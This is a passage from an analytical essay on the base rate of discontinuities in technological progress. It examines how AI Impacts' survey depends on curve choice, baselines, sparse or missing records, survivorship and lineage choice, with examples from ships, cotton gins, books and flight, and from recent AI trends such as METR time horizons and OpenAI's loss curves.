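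Splitting the trend seems more sensible here, because a forecaster in 1963 would presumably have given more weight to recent decades than to the era of the earliest cars. Grace concedes that splitting arguably makes sense when the stretches are this well defined. Still, the jumps are a side effect of jet engines suddenly making the record rise much faster.

### Jumps and changes of pace

Grace found that ten of the 38 trends sometimes looked linear and sometimes exponential, and all ten had discontinuities. About half of the 20 trends with a consistent shape had one. An unclear shape could lead to a discontinuity or result from it. It makes the next record harder to predict, but a sudden jump can also make a trend that had looked linear look exponential. To use an unclear shape as a warning sign, a forecaster would need to know whether the shape was already unclear before the jump.

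Sharp changes of pace pose a similar problem. They coincided with a discontinuity in 14 of the 15 trends that had them. Only 20 of the 38 trends had any discontinuity, so we would expect about eight of the 15 to have one if the two were unrelated. The association is strong if Grace's quick counts are right.

Part of it follows from the formula. If progress becomes *r* times faster and the next record arrives *g* years after the last:

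size of the jump = (*r* − 1) × *g*

The pace of progress in superconductors rose about fourteenfold, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. At the faster pace, a gap of ten months between records is enough to produce a ten-year discontinuity measured against the slower pace, even if progress is steady.

When records are far apart, a much milder acceleration has the same effect. AI Impacts reports that the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the printing press. Because the data points are 50 or 100 years apart, steady growth at the new pace would appear as a jump of about 70 or 140 years at the first point after the change. Grace did not count any of the jumps in book production as robust, partly because the points are so far apart.

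The 14 in 15 figure is not good evidence that jumps cause faster progress, since a change of pace can produce both. A discontinuity may still be a useful sign that progress will stay fast, as Grace suggests.

### Judging robustness by eye

The robustness test removes 25 of the survey's 39 large discontinuities, so the results depend heavily on Grace's judgement. She required a larger jump where the earlier trend was more ambiguous, but she set no numerical threshold.

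Bridge spans show how much such judgements can vary. The survey's main page lists eight discontinuities and describes five as robust to slight changes in the extrapolation. Applying a different but also defensible standard, Grace writes in her summary that only the George Washington Bridge seemed to her clearly out of line with what came before.

Neither requires a jump to remain large on a different type of curve. The George Washington Bridge and the *Great Eastern* would both fail that stricter test. The 1987 superconductor would fail too, if an exponential were a plausible fit. The record temperature was 4.2 kelvin in 1911, around 30 in 1986 and over 90 in 1987, so the jump is roughly 40 years of progress on an exponential, compared with 140 on a straight line. Although AI Impacts preferred exponentials in ambiguous cases, it chose a line for superconductors, so it presumably thought the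 line fitted clearly better.

Nuclear weapons would easily count as a discontinuity under any reasonable choice of curve. Explosives took a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, and a simple hyperbola through that period reaches infinity about 330 years after it ends. Even on this curve, the 1945 jump is therefore worth about 330 years of progress.

A researcher could replace the judgement by eye with a rule. For example, the rule could count a jump only if it falls far outside the scatter of earlier records around every curve that fits them about equally well. But many of these trends have few earlier records, so the estimate of the scatter would be poor.

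### Describing the past or simulating a forecast

Some of these disagreements arise because researchers are asking different questions. Korzekwa distinguishes between how technology progressed and how well someone would have predicted that progress at the time. The same calculation usually answers both questions, but not always.

One of his examples is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. Steamships had been getting faster for decades by then, but it was unclear whether their progress was linear or exponential. Later voyages showed that it was linear, so a historian might say that ships would have needed 500 years to match the aeroplane. A forecaster in 1919 might have fitted an exponential and been wrong by far fewer years.

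AI Impacts counts the second transatlantic telegraph cable as 1,335 years of progress. This correctly describes the record, but the first cable had worked extremely badly, and the second performed about as well as a good telegraph cable normally did at the time. Korzekwa points out that a forecaster in the early 1860s would have asked how soon someone would fund another attempt and how long it would take to get a normal cable working. They would have had little reason to extrapolate from the earlier records, and their forecast would not have been off by a thousand years.

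Forecasters at the time could also have done worse than the survey's trends suggest. Nobody in the past had a worldwide list of the tallest buildings or longest bridges, and perhaps nobody in 1945 knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear programmes. Someone who knew only part of the record might have been surprised by advances that look unremarkable now.

AI Impacts concentrated on description because, according to Korzekwa, descriptions are easier to reuse and compare across technologies, and they don't require anyone to guess what an imaginary forecaster would have thought. But the survey's method mixes description with forecasting. The researchers fitted each trend only to earlier records, as a forecaster would have to, but ignored everything else a forecaster might have known.

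For a base rate, the simulated forecast is the more relevant of the two. Someone who extrapolates an AI trend today doesn't know what shape the trend will have after another 20 years of data, and wants to know how often people in that position have been badly wrong. They can't learn this from a description that uses later data.

Epoch AI has automated such a simulation for recent AI progress. It fits eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of a series and scores each on how well it predicts the next six months. It then adds one more data point and repeats. On the three measures that had accelerated, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth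 rate.

This is a better test than judging the fit by eye, but it still uses some hindsight. Someone forecasting in early 2024 would not have known that reasoning models were about to become a separate category. The method also needs at least four or five points before the first forecast, and preferably many more after it, which rules out much of the historical data.

### Testing for a break

Statisticians have formal tests for whether a trend changed at a particular date, an event they call a structural break. The best known is the Chow test. The researcher fits one line to the whole series, then fits separate lines to the points before and after the suspected break, and compares the errors:

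*F* = ((*E*₁ − *E*₂) ÷ *k*) ÷ (*E*₂ ÷ (*n* − 2*k*))

*E*₁ is the sum of the squared errors around the single line, and *E*₂ is the sum around the two separate lines. There are *n* data points, and *k* = 2 quantities define each line (its height and its slope). A large *F* means that splitting the series reduced the errors by more than would usually happen by chance.

Fitting a bent line instead of a straight one is guaranteed to reduce the size of the jump somewhat. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objected that a better fit from a bent line doesn't show a real change, because anyone can draw a straight line and then bend it to hit the last point exactly.

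The test allows for this if the researcher chose the date beforehand. Suppose 20 records have squared errors totaling 100 around one line and 60 around two, which gives an *F* of about 5.3. For a date fixed in advance, the usual 5 percent threshold is about 3.6, so the break is statistically significant. But if the researcher tried every date in the middle 70 percent of the series and kept the best one, the threshold rises to 6 or more, and the same break is no longer significant. A random series almost always has some date at which it seems to bend, so picking the best date inflates the result in the same way as picking the best metric.

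Choosing the date of a break from a graph is also a search, as is testing for a break in the explosives trend in 1945 because nuclear weapons were first used that year.

Epoch AI handles this in one of its eight curves with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises each extra parameter. The curve bends only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty. Epoch AI also predicts later data, which is a more direct check because a spurious bend will usually make forecasts worse.

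These tests are of limited use for discontinuities. A single record after a jump cannot show whether progress has become faster or has made one leap and will return to its old pace. The standard versions also assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful for records because a metric that is ahead of its trend tends to stay ahead until the trend catches up.

A real break may also occur in only part of the field. The frontier of Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum writer nostalgebraist separated the index by company and found that OpenAI's models began improving faster at that point, but Anthropic's had no similar break until late 2025. A test on the combined record would give one date for two breaks about a year apart.

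### How far back the baseline goes

The choice of baseline can matter even more than the choice of curve. Matrix multiplication, a basic operation in scientific computing and AI, is an extreme example. The number of steps needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices grows roughly as *n* raised to some power, and a lower exponent means a faster method. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.807 in 1969. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had reduced it to 2.3755 by 1990, and by 2024 it was 2.3713. In 2026 OpenAI used AI to find a method with an exponent of 2.25 and to prove that no method can do better.

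The sizes below are not AI Impacts' own. They come from applying its formula, with a linear trend, to these exponents.

| Baseline | Fall in the exponent | Fall per year | Size of the 2026 jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 to 2024 | 0.436 | 0.0079 | About 13 years |
| 1990 to 2024 | 0.0041 | 0.00012 | About 1,000 years |

The final drop is 0.121 in both rows. A drop of that size would take about 15 years at the faster pace and about 1,000 years at the slower one, but it came two years after the previous record.

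The later baseline is more convincing. In 1990, extrapolating the average pace since 1969 would have put the exponent at 2, the lowest conceivable value, by about 2008. Instead it barely moved for 34 years, so by 2024 there was plenty of evidence that the fast period had ended. The figure of 1,000 years is unreliable because it comes from dividing by a very small number, but the jump would still have been worth nearly 200 years if the recent pace had been five times faster. The result can reasonably be called a large discontinuity, though its exact size is uncertain.

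AI Impacts' published rules cover when to start a new trend after progress speeds up, but include no comparable rule for when it slows down. Averaging over a long history that includes an early burst makes later jumps look smaller, while starting the baseline in a lull makes almost any revival look dramatic.

The same issue affects forecasts of AI ability. The research group METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another forum post, compares METR's original estimate that this length doubles every seven months with a newer estimate, based on recent models, that it doubles about every three and a half months. A model that quadrupled the record would represent 14 months of progress on the older trend and about seven on the newer one.

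### The acceleration in pretraining loss

The baseline also affects how to interpret METR's finding that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling seven times faster since early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham used 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of the company's own code. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026 and left out an unreleased internal model.

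The slow earlier line covers a period in which OpenAI made little progress on this measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they came out nearly three years apart. He attributes OpenAI's progress in those years almost entirely to later stages of training and to reasoning, neither of which this measure includes.

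If the baseline started at GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, the earlier pace would be even slower and the acceleration even greater. If the baseline covered the whole period up to November 2026, the average fall in loss would be very roughly 0.05 a year, and the recent pace of 0.156 would be about three times that.

There is also a fairly ordinary explanation for the change. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the break, then fixed its problems, applied the research it had accumulated and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely true, but treats it as the default.

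If gw is right, the sevenfold figure compares a stall with the recovery from it, so it is a poor guide to how fast loss will fall once OpenAI has caught up. The models did improve quickly in 2026, so the acceleration is real, but less than a year of data after the break is too little for METR's fitted line to show whether it will last.

Measurement problems could also have distorted the baseline. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into the pieces a model predicts. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published scores may not correct for this. If the new pieces are longer on average, each is harder to predict, so uncorrected scores would understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI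 says the test sample is small.

Data from other companies would help separate these explanations. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A general advance in pretraining methods would probably appear in Anthropic's figures too, perhaps at a different date, but a stall specific to OpenAI should not.

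## Gaps and survivors in the historical record

Few historical series are as complete as the one for OpenAI's models. Some past achievements were never recorded, or the records have been lost. Others fell between the dates with known figures. Some technologies failed before anyone kept figures on them.

Lost records and infrequently reported figures can each create false jumps and hide real ones. Omitting failed technologies rarely creates a false jump in an existing trend, because a machine that didn't work would not have set a performance record. But the omission hides any jumps that led to no further progress, and it removes many technologies that had no jumps from the denominator of the base rate.

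### How a gap can look like a jump

A gap in the data doesn't create a discontinuity by itself. If a metric grows steadily and nobody measures it for 80 years, the next figure will contain 80 years of progress. AI Impacts' formula subtracts the 80 years that passed, so the discontinuity is zero.

This works only if the pace stays the same. Suppose a metric grows by 0.5 percent a year for a century and by 3 percent a year for the next fifty years, and the only surviving figures are for years 0, 100 and 150. The last fifty years bring as much progress as about 300 years at the old pace. After subtracting the fifty years that passed, a researcher would report a discontinuity of about 250 years, even though no single year brought more than six years of progress at the old pace. The table shows how the size of the apparent discontinuity depends on the gap between year 100 and the next surviving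 figure.

| Years until the next figure | Apparent jump |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years |
| 5 | 25 years |
| 10 | 50 years |
| 25 | About 125 years |
| 50 | About 250 years |

With yearly figures there would be no discontinuity at all, since five years is below the threshold.

Sparse data can also hide a discontinuity. Suppose a metric advances by a century's worth of progress in year 101 and then stays flat until year 200. Yearly figures would show a 99-year discontinuity, while figures for years 0, 100 and 200 would show steady growth.

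If the pause comes before the leap, even complete records don't help, because the formula subtracts the length of the pause from the years of progress the leap represents. In 1311, for example, Lincoln Cathedral beat the Great Pyramid's height by about 13 metres. That was some 700 years of progress at the average rate up to then, but almost 3,900 years had passed, so the cathedral doesn't count as a discontinuity. The Washington Monument beat Lincoln by only 9 metres in 1884, or about 680 years of progress, but because only 573 years had passed, it counts as a large discontinuity of 106 years. The formula in effect assumes that people kept expecting the old trend to resume. Someone in 1300 who had concluded that nobody would ever build higher than the Egyptians would have been more surprised by Lincoln than the formula implies.

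### Books counted once a century

Data on book production in Western Europe consist of one figure per century until 1500 and one every fifty years after that. Each figure gives the number of books made in the previous hundred years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* calculates discontinuities of 161 years in 900, 134 in 1200, 23 in 1300, 180 in 1500 and 138 in 1550. Three of the five came before Gutenberg's press. AI Impacts cautions that a hundred-year jump in data this sparse might be imperceptible from one year to the next.

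The jump of 1500, for example, reflects the preceding century, in which scribes and printers made about 6.4 times as many books as in the century before that. If production had grown at a steady rate over those hundred years, it would have risen about 1.9 percent a year, a little under three times the previous rate, and no single year would have been even two years ahead of the trend.

Errors in the figures can have the same effect. Before printing, production doubled about every 104 years, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two is off by about a century of progress. Errors of that size are quite possible, because the two historians who made the estimates started from a sample of surviving manuscripts and applied many corrections for the places and periods it over-represents. AI Impacts calls the results "extremely non-robust".

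Losing the same share of books in every century doesn't affect measured growth. But if the surviving share doubles from one century to the next, an uncorrected count will include 104 years of progress that never happened. For printed books, the historians multiplied the titles in library catalogues by cautious guesses at print runs and made no allowance for books that have left no trace. Their figures may therefore understate the rise after 1450.

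Missing data may also have hidden a real discontinuity in the cost of making a book. AI Impacts wanted a measure such as pages produced per worker per hour, which should show the effect of the press directly, but found no series that went back far enough. It cites one estimate that the press cut the cost of a book about 340-fold. There are only 32 price quotations for books in England from before 1450. Prices had also dropped steeply around 1350, possibly because paper was replacing parchment, so it is hard to say what trend the press departed from. The survey therefore records no robust discontinuity in book prices, although there may well have been one.

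### Cotton gins before Whitney

The two apparent thousand-year jumps in cotton ginning have a similar explanation. AI Impacts' series starts at one pound of cotton per person per day in 4000 BC. The next credible figures are 32.5 pounds for a foot-powered gin in 1747 and 125 pounds for Joseph Eve's self-feeding gin in 1788. Growth up to 1747 averages about 0.05 percent a year, a rate at which output takes almost 1,400 years to double. Almost any worthwhile improvement will look like a thousand years of progress after such a long gap.

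Grace suggests that both machines might prove to be part of fast incremental progress if the missing data were available. The survey excludes them from its total of 88 discontinuities, following AI Impacts' rule against scoring a record when it expects that earlier data are missing. Counting them would have raised the share of trends with a large discontinuity from 39 to 42 percent.

Gaps in the data might not fully explain the apparent discontinuity, though. AI Impacts estimates that growth rose from about 0.05 percent a year to about 4 percent. If this had happened all at once, the first year of faster growth would have been 79 years ahead of the trend, even in yearly data. There was no discontinuity only if the acceleration was also gradual, and the data are too sparse to show whether it was.

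The result for Eli Whitney's gin depends on these two doubtful figures. The researchers started a new trend after the two jumps, so they compared the improved Whitney gin of 1795, at 333 pounds, with growth of about 3 percent a year and found a discontinuity of 23 years. The discontinuity would have been more than a thousand years if they had compared the gin with average growth since 4000 BC, so it looks modest only because figures survive for two obscure predecessors.

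AI Impacts also has no credible figure for Whitney's original machine of 1793, which other people copied and improved almost immediately. If the original accounted for half of the progress since Eve's gin, it was a 13-year discontinuity and the 1795 version was not a discontinuity. Whitney's own estimate was equivalent to 1,250 pounds per person per day, but AI Impacts rejected it because later, better gins did not reach 400. Accepting it would have made the original gin a jump of about 65 years. Some checking of this kind is unavoidable, because an inventor's boast is more likely to survive in the record than a planter's ordinary experience.

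Some direct evidence points to progress that the series misses. In trials published in 1879, gins usually produced more than similarly named gins in AI Impacts' data. AI Impacts attributes this to modest improvements within each type of machine, which a list of famous inventions would leave out. *After the great inventions* (Maw 2021), a study of British cotton spinning, cites similar findings for eighteenth-century watchmaking, where small improvements raised productivity rapidly without any major invention. Angela Lakwete, the historian whose book supplied much of the data on gins, also argues for continuity, though AI Impacts notes that she may mean something different by the word.

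### Progress of uncertain date

When AI Impacts knows only that an improvement came between two dates, it uses the later one. This makes the improvement look later than it may have been and the next one look earlier.

Suppose a metric starts at 0 and gains one unit a year until it reaches 100 in year 100. The next record, 116, comes at some point between years 105 and 110, and a record of 132 follows in year 115. The sizes of the two jumps depend on the date of the middle record:

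| Date used for the record of 116 | Size of that jump | Size of the next jump |
|---|---|---|
| Year 105 | 11 years | About 4 years |
| Year 110 | 6 years | About 10 years |

If the true date is year 105, the rule hides a real discontinuity and creates a false one ten years later. The count stays the same here, but slightly different numbers could raise or lower it.

When a source gives a range such as 10 to 12, AI Impacts enters 10, which also makes the next gain look larger. AI Impacts is aware of this and may add a note if the higher figure is likely and would affect the next point. Cotton gins have a further problem, because AI Impacts dated each gin by when someone reported its output, which may be years after it was built.

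Dating errors of a few years matter mainly for moderate discontinuities, many of which are close to the ten-year threshold. A large discontinuity usually stays above the threshold unless the dates are off by decades, as they could be for ancient and medieval records.

### The *Great Eastern* and the missing civilian ships

The lack of a full list of large ships has little effect on the estimate for the *Great Eastern*. The largest ship in the world was always at least as large as the largest ship in the British navy. In 1855, three years before the *Great Eastern*, the world's largest ship was the liner *Persia*, which was only about 4 percent larger than the navy's biggest. Since the record for all ships started at or above the navy's record and ended barely above it, it can't have risen much faster than the navy's. Using the *Persia* as the last record before the *Great Eastern* reduces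 the jump in weight from 407 years to about 380.

Any forgotten civilian ships from earlier centuries would only strengthen the case that the *Great Eastern* was a discontinuity. If some merchant ship of 1700 was larger than every warship, the record rose more slowly after that, and the *Great Eastern* was even further above the trend. A forgotten, very large ship from 1856 or 1857 would weaken the case, but AI Impacts knows of none. This reasoning assumes that the trend was exponential, and it doesn't settle which curve to fit.

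Using only famous ships would have been much worse. *The Evolution of Size*, a comparison chart on the enthusiasts' website The Great Ocean Liners, lists the *Great Western* of 1838 at 1,340 gross tons and the *Great Britain* of 1845 at 3,270, which is growth of almost 14 percent a year. At that rate, ships would have reached about 17,000 tons by 1858, so the *Great Eastern*, at 18,915 tons, would have been less than a year ahead of the trend.

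But the pace had not lasted. If it had, the largest ship of 1855 would have been more than 60 percent as big as the *Great Eastern*. That ship, the *Persia*, weighed about a fifth as much. The chart goes straight from the *Great Britain* to the *Great Eastern*, so it doesn't show the years of slow growth between them.

### Wartime secrecy

Secrecy can make an army's steady progress look like a sudden jump if the army reveals it all at once. It can also hide a real jump if nobody ever learns what a weapon could do.

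The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to hand over a Paris Gun to the Allies, but the German army dismantled its guns and never did, so nobody knows exactly what they could do. Grace thinks this hardly matters. People in Paris saw the shells land, the gun's position about 70 miles away is known, and a shell's range largely determines how high it went. It would be harder to rule out a forgotten test gun that reached half the height a few years earlier.

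Secrecy about nuclear weapons probably affected how surprised people were more than it affected the size of the jump. A nuclear bomb needs a critical mass of material to work at all, and there is no sign of a hidden series of weaker bombs before 1945. Historians have also had decades to recover wartime dates, so secrecy should distort an old trend less than a current one such as AI progress, where forecasters see mainly the models that companies choose to release.

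### Jumps before and after 1800

Nine of the ten events behind the large robust discontinuities happened after 1800. Grace suggests two reasons: much more data survive from recent centuries, and progress has sped up. The dates of all 88 discontinuities in AI Impacts' data give some support to the first.

| | Before 1800 | After 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 7 | 42 |
| Large | 16 | 23 |
| All | 23 | 65 |
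| Large and robust | 3 | 11 |

Most of the discontinuities before 1800 are large, while most of those after 1800 are moderate. Medieval engineers probably did not make century-sized leaps more often than small ones. Sparse data would produce this pattern, because a jump equal to 20 years of progress can't be detected in figures that are a century apart. Slow early growth also makes any jump that does show up look very large.

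Only three of the 16 large early jumps were judged robust, all of them for the Pyramid of Djoser, compared with 11 of 23 after 1800. The Chakzam Bridge of 1430, one of the early jumps, is 2,230 years ahead of the trend in bridge spans, but that trend rests on only four earlier record bridges, spread over about 1,400 years. If someone had built a span nearly as long in the year 500 and no record of it survived, that earlier bridge would have been the discontinuity instead of the Chakzam Bridge.

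Better data can't be the whole explanation, since records have kept improving and the number of jumps has not obviously kept rising. Grace counts nine robust events since 1900, seven of which had happened by 1960. Records may already have been good enough by 1900 to catch most jumps, however. Acceleration may explain some of the rest. A discontinuity is measured against the past pace of progress, so jumps should be most common while progress is speeding up and rarer once the new pace is established.

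Data from before 1800 are of little use for forecasting a modern metric. The many centuries without a known jump and the large jumps known from that period are both weak evidence about whether jumps are rare or common.

### What a series of records leaves out

A series of records includes a result only if it beat every earlier one, so even a complete series omits most of what people achieved.

The record of superconductor discoveries may show a selection effect. The record-breaking superconductor of 1987 was a cuprate, one of a new family of materials. The first cuprate, found a year earlier, was a much smaller advance. Grace wondered why the least surprising cuprate came first, and guessed that there were many unsurprising ones, but that a material becomes famous only if people discover it before more exciting ones. If so, we can infer little about how the research went from the neat order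 of the discoveries.

Ships after the *Great Eastern* are a clearer case. The *City of Paris* (1889) measured 10,499 gross tons and the *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse* (1897) measured 14,349. Both were several times the size of the *Great Britain*, but neither set a record. Sempere (2019), in *Discontinuity from the SS Great Eastern*, credits competition between liner companies with preventing another discontinuity. Competition may have helped, but no ship could have caused a discontinuity in length for the first 41 years, because none was longer than the *Great Eastern*.

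### How many records to expect from luck

In the simplest model of records, every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, as if engineers were rolling dice and learning nothing. After *n* attempts, each of them is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one has set a record is 1/*n*. The expected number of records is therefore:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58

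If attempts are independent draws from the same distribution, the expected number of records grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, reaching about 5 after a hundred attempts, 7.5 after a thousand and 14 after a million. After any number of attempts, there is a 50 percent chance that the same number again will bring no new record, so a pause as long as the whole previous history is not unusual. However, records can arrive at a steady rate if the number of attempts per year grows exponentially, because the logarithm of the total then grows steadily.

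Luck alone can also produce discontinuities. Suppose there is one attempt a year, each with a 1 percent chance of beating the record. Suppose also that new records exceed old ones by an average of 20 years' worth of past progress, and that these margins follow an exponential distribution, so small ones are more common than large ones. About one new record in ten would then be at least ten years ahead of the trend, but only about one in 900 would be a hundred years ahead. So chance might explain a fair number of moderate discontinuities, but it is a poor explanation for large ones unless the margins vary much more widely than this.

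### Records in tasks where every attempt counts

To see how real records compare with this model, a researcher needs to know about the attempts that failed to set one. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks. The tasks come from nine sources:

- superconducting materials, sorted into 33 chemical families
- protein structures
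- AI benchmarks
- contests in computational biomedicine
- two collections of data science contests
- programming contests on hard computational problems
- lap speeds at 41 Formula 1 circuits
- laboratory experiments in which chains of people tried to improve a wheel

Every attempt has a score, so the researchers could see the failures as well as the records. They measured time in attempts instead of years.

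In all nine sources, records accumulated faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts but more slowly than in direct proportion to it. People therefore set records more often than they would if each attempt were an independent random draw, but new records still get harder to set. Records also came in bursts separated by very long waits. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the remaining wait was likely to be. As a result, similar tasks ended up with very different numbers of records.

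Yin and Wang explain this with a model that has two kinds of attempt. A radical attempt replaces every component of a solution at random. An incremental attempt takes the best existing solution and tries to improve one component, moving on to the next when it succeeds. A run of easy refinements then follows a breakthrough. In this model, the number of records grows roughly as *n* divided by ln *n* if at least some attempts are incremental.

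The model implies that records should come faster when everyone can see the best solution so far. Some of the programming contests hid entries for the first two days, which made it possible to test this. Entrants set about 2.3 times as many records in periods when they could see each other's solutions as in comparable periods when they could not.

Part of the pattern may arise because some tasks are harder than others. Hard tasks will have long waits both before and after any given moment, and easy tasks will have short ones. Pooling them would make long waits seem to predict long waits even if records within each task came at random.

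Yin and Wang studied the number and timing of records, but not their size, so their results do not provide a rate of discontinuities. If records cluster, several of the survey's jumps in quick succession are weaker evidence than the same number spread over different periods and fields. The long pauses between records are also a reason to be cautious about treating a trend as finished.

Their superconductor data cover almost 20,000 materials, including those that never held the record, so they could help test Grace's guess about the cuprates. But even these data probably leave out many failures, because a chemist who makes a compound that doesn't superconduct has little reason to report it.

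### Technologies with no figures

A technology that fails early usually leaves no data series. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, but it was so big that people wrote down its dimensions. An equally unsuccessful loom or pump might have left nothing, even if it was far ahead of its time on some metric. Several attempts to lay an Atlantic telegraph cable failed before one succeeded in August 1858. None appears in the record of message speeds, because none carried a message across. Their absence doesn't make the jump of 1858 false, but it makes the cable look as if no earlier attempts had led up to it.

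Omitting failed technologies from the historical record could bias the base rate in either direction. Many of them presumably never made a jump on any metric, so omitting them makes jumps look too common. But others may have jumped ahead on one measure and failed on cost or reliability, and omitting those has the opposite effect.

There is little direct evidence on which technologies have usable figures. In the catalogues that M'Hamdi and Jeong used, 246 of 907 candidate measures (27 percent) had too few records to analyse, even though the electronics industry is unusually well documented. The catalogues also list only components that someone offered for sale. Famous technologies may also lack good figures. *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, a summary of a historian's conference poster, says that very few historians have seriously studied the gin itself, rather than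 its effects on slavery and the cotton trade.

Without such evidence, the possible error is large. Suppose 32 percent of technologies with figures had a large robust discontinuity, and an equal number of technologies have no figures. The overall share could be anywhere from 16 percent, if none of the undocumented technologies had one, to 66 percent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but better curve-fitting can't narrow the range. A researcher could start with all the machines in an old trade catalogue or exhibition guide, and check how many have enough surviving figures to form a trend and what became of the rest.

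## Deciding which earlier technologies a jump is compared with

Even with complete figures for every machine in such a catalogue, a researcher would still have to decide which machines belong in the same series, or lineage. AI Impacts compared the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic with ocean liners and found a large discontinuity. But the flight wasn't a speed record for aeroplanes, because a French racing plane had flown faster in 1913.

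Economists often group technologies by paradigm instead of by purpose. Giovanni Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, adapted the idea from Thomas Kuhn's account of science. A technological paradigm is a pattern for solving selected problems using particular scientific principles and materials. Dosi calls the path of ordinary progress within a paradigm a trajectory. On this account, liners and aeroplanes follow separate trajectories even though both carry people across oceans.

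Dosi associates continuous change with progress along a trajectory, and discontinuous change with the arrival of a new paradigm. AI Impacts instead defines discontinuity by departure from a trend. The *Great Eastern* was a huge leap in ship size but not a new paradigm, and a new paradigm often starts well below the existing record, so it breaks no trend at first.

AI Impacts mostly grouped technologies by what they did. The table shows five of its ten large robust events compared with a narrower lineage.

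| Event | Lineage in the survey | Narrower lineage | Place in the narrower lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Anything that carried messages across the Atlantic | Telegraphs | Much slower than lines on land |
| Non-stop flight, 1919 | Anything that carried passengers across | Aeroplanes | Not a speed record |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Anything that could carry a weapon across | Rockets | The latest step in a rapid rise |
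| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | All explosives | Fission weapons | First of their kind |
| Superconductor, 1987 | All superconductors | Cuprates | One of the first |

In the last two rows, the narrower lineage has too little history to contain a trend, so nuclear weapons would drop out of the count if a researcher treated them as a separate lineage. The same choice could remove almost any jump that came from a new paradigm. Five of the 12 trends with a large robust discontinuity (explosives, superconductors and the three Atlantic trends) depend on new paradigms. Starting a new lineage for each new paradigm would cut the share from 12 in 38 to 7 in 38, or 18 percent, even before adding the new lineages to the denominator.

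The better grouping depends on what the forecaster needs to predict. The owner of a shipping line in 1910 needed the wide grouping, because aeroplanes would eventually take the line's passengers however much their engines differed from ships' engines. An aeroplane designer trying to predict the speed of next year's models needed the narrow one.

### The flight of 1919

By 1919, liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. They had gained at most 30 miles an hour in that time, or less than 0.4 miles an hour per year. That June, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across the Atlantic in around 16 hours. They flew at very roughly 120 miles an hour, about four times the best liner's 30. At their earlier rate of improvement, liners would have needed more than 200 years to match the aeroplane.

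Aeroplanes had no comparable jump in speed. They went from the Wright Flyer's 30 miles an hour in 1903 to Alcock and Brown's 120 in 1919, an average gain of under 6 miles an hour each year. Over the same period, their range grew from a few hundred feet to the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the ocean nonstop, doubling about every 14 months. An aeroplane with a range of 800 miles was no use for setting an Atlantic record, however fast it was. Stopping on the way didn't help much, as an American flying boat that crossed in stages a few weeks before Alcock and Brown took longer than a liner.

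Range was therefore an entry threshold, a minimum that a technology must reach on one measure before its results on another count. The war may have delayed the crossing further. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the first non-stop flight but suspended it during the fighting, and several teams prepared to compete as soon as peace returned.

### When crossing curves produce a jump

Suppose the best older technology, like the liner, starts at 100 units and gains one unit a year, while a new rival starts at 20 and gains five. Both reach 120 units in year 20. If the rival can compete from the start, the record across both technologies rises by one unit a year until year 20 and by five a year after that, so its growth rate changes but the record doesn't jump.

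If something shuts the rival out for a while after it draws level, the record does jump:

size of the jump = (rival's yearly gain ÷ old technology's yearly gain − 1) × years shut out

With a rival that improves five times as fast, the results are:

| Years shut out after drawing level | Size of the jump |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 2.5 | 10 years |
| 10 | 40 years |
| 25 | 100 years |

This formula is the same as the one for a sudden change of pace, except that the years of exclusion replace the gap between records. Aeroplanes were about level with liners in 1903, improved at least 15 times as fast, and couldn't compete for 16 years. The formula therefore gives a jump of at least about 220 years, which is consistent with the direct calculation.

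When the rival improves 15 times as fast, excluding it for nine months is enough to produce a moderate discontinuity, and excluding it for a little over seven years produces a large one. So the bend in the trend can count as a small jump if records are far enough apart. If the Wright Flyer had had enough range to qualify, it would have been only six years ahead of the liners, but an aeroplane built a year later, with an average year's gain in speed, would have been about 14 years ahead of the liners' old pace. Without the entry threshold, the large discontinuity would have disappeared, though AI Impacts' formula might still have recorded a moderate one.

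### Missiles and the speed they need

The entry threshold for missiles was stricter, because a missile's range and speed are physically linked. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight and follows roughly the path of a thrown ball. To land on the other side of an ocean, it has to be going very fast when its engines stop. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the most efficient throw gives:

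speed over the ground = √(*g* × range ÷ 2)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a range of 1,600 miles, the speed is about 3,550 metres per second, or 8,000 miles an hour. A ballistic missile can't cross the Atlantic slowly, as an aeroplane with enough fuel can.

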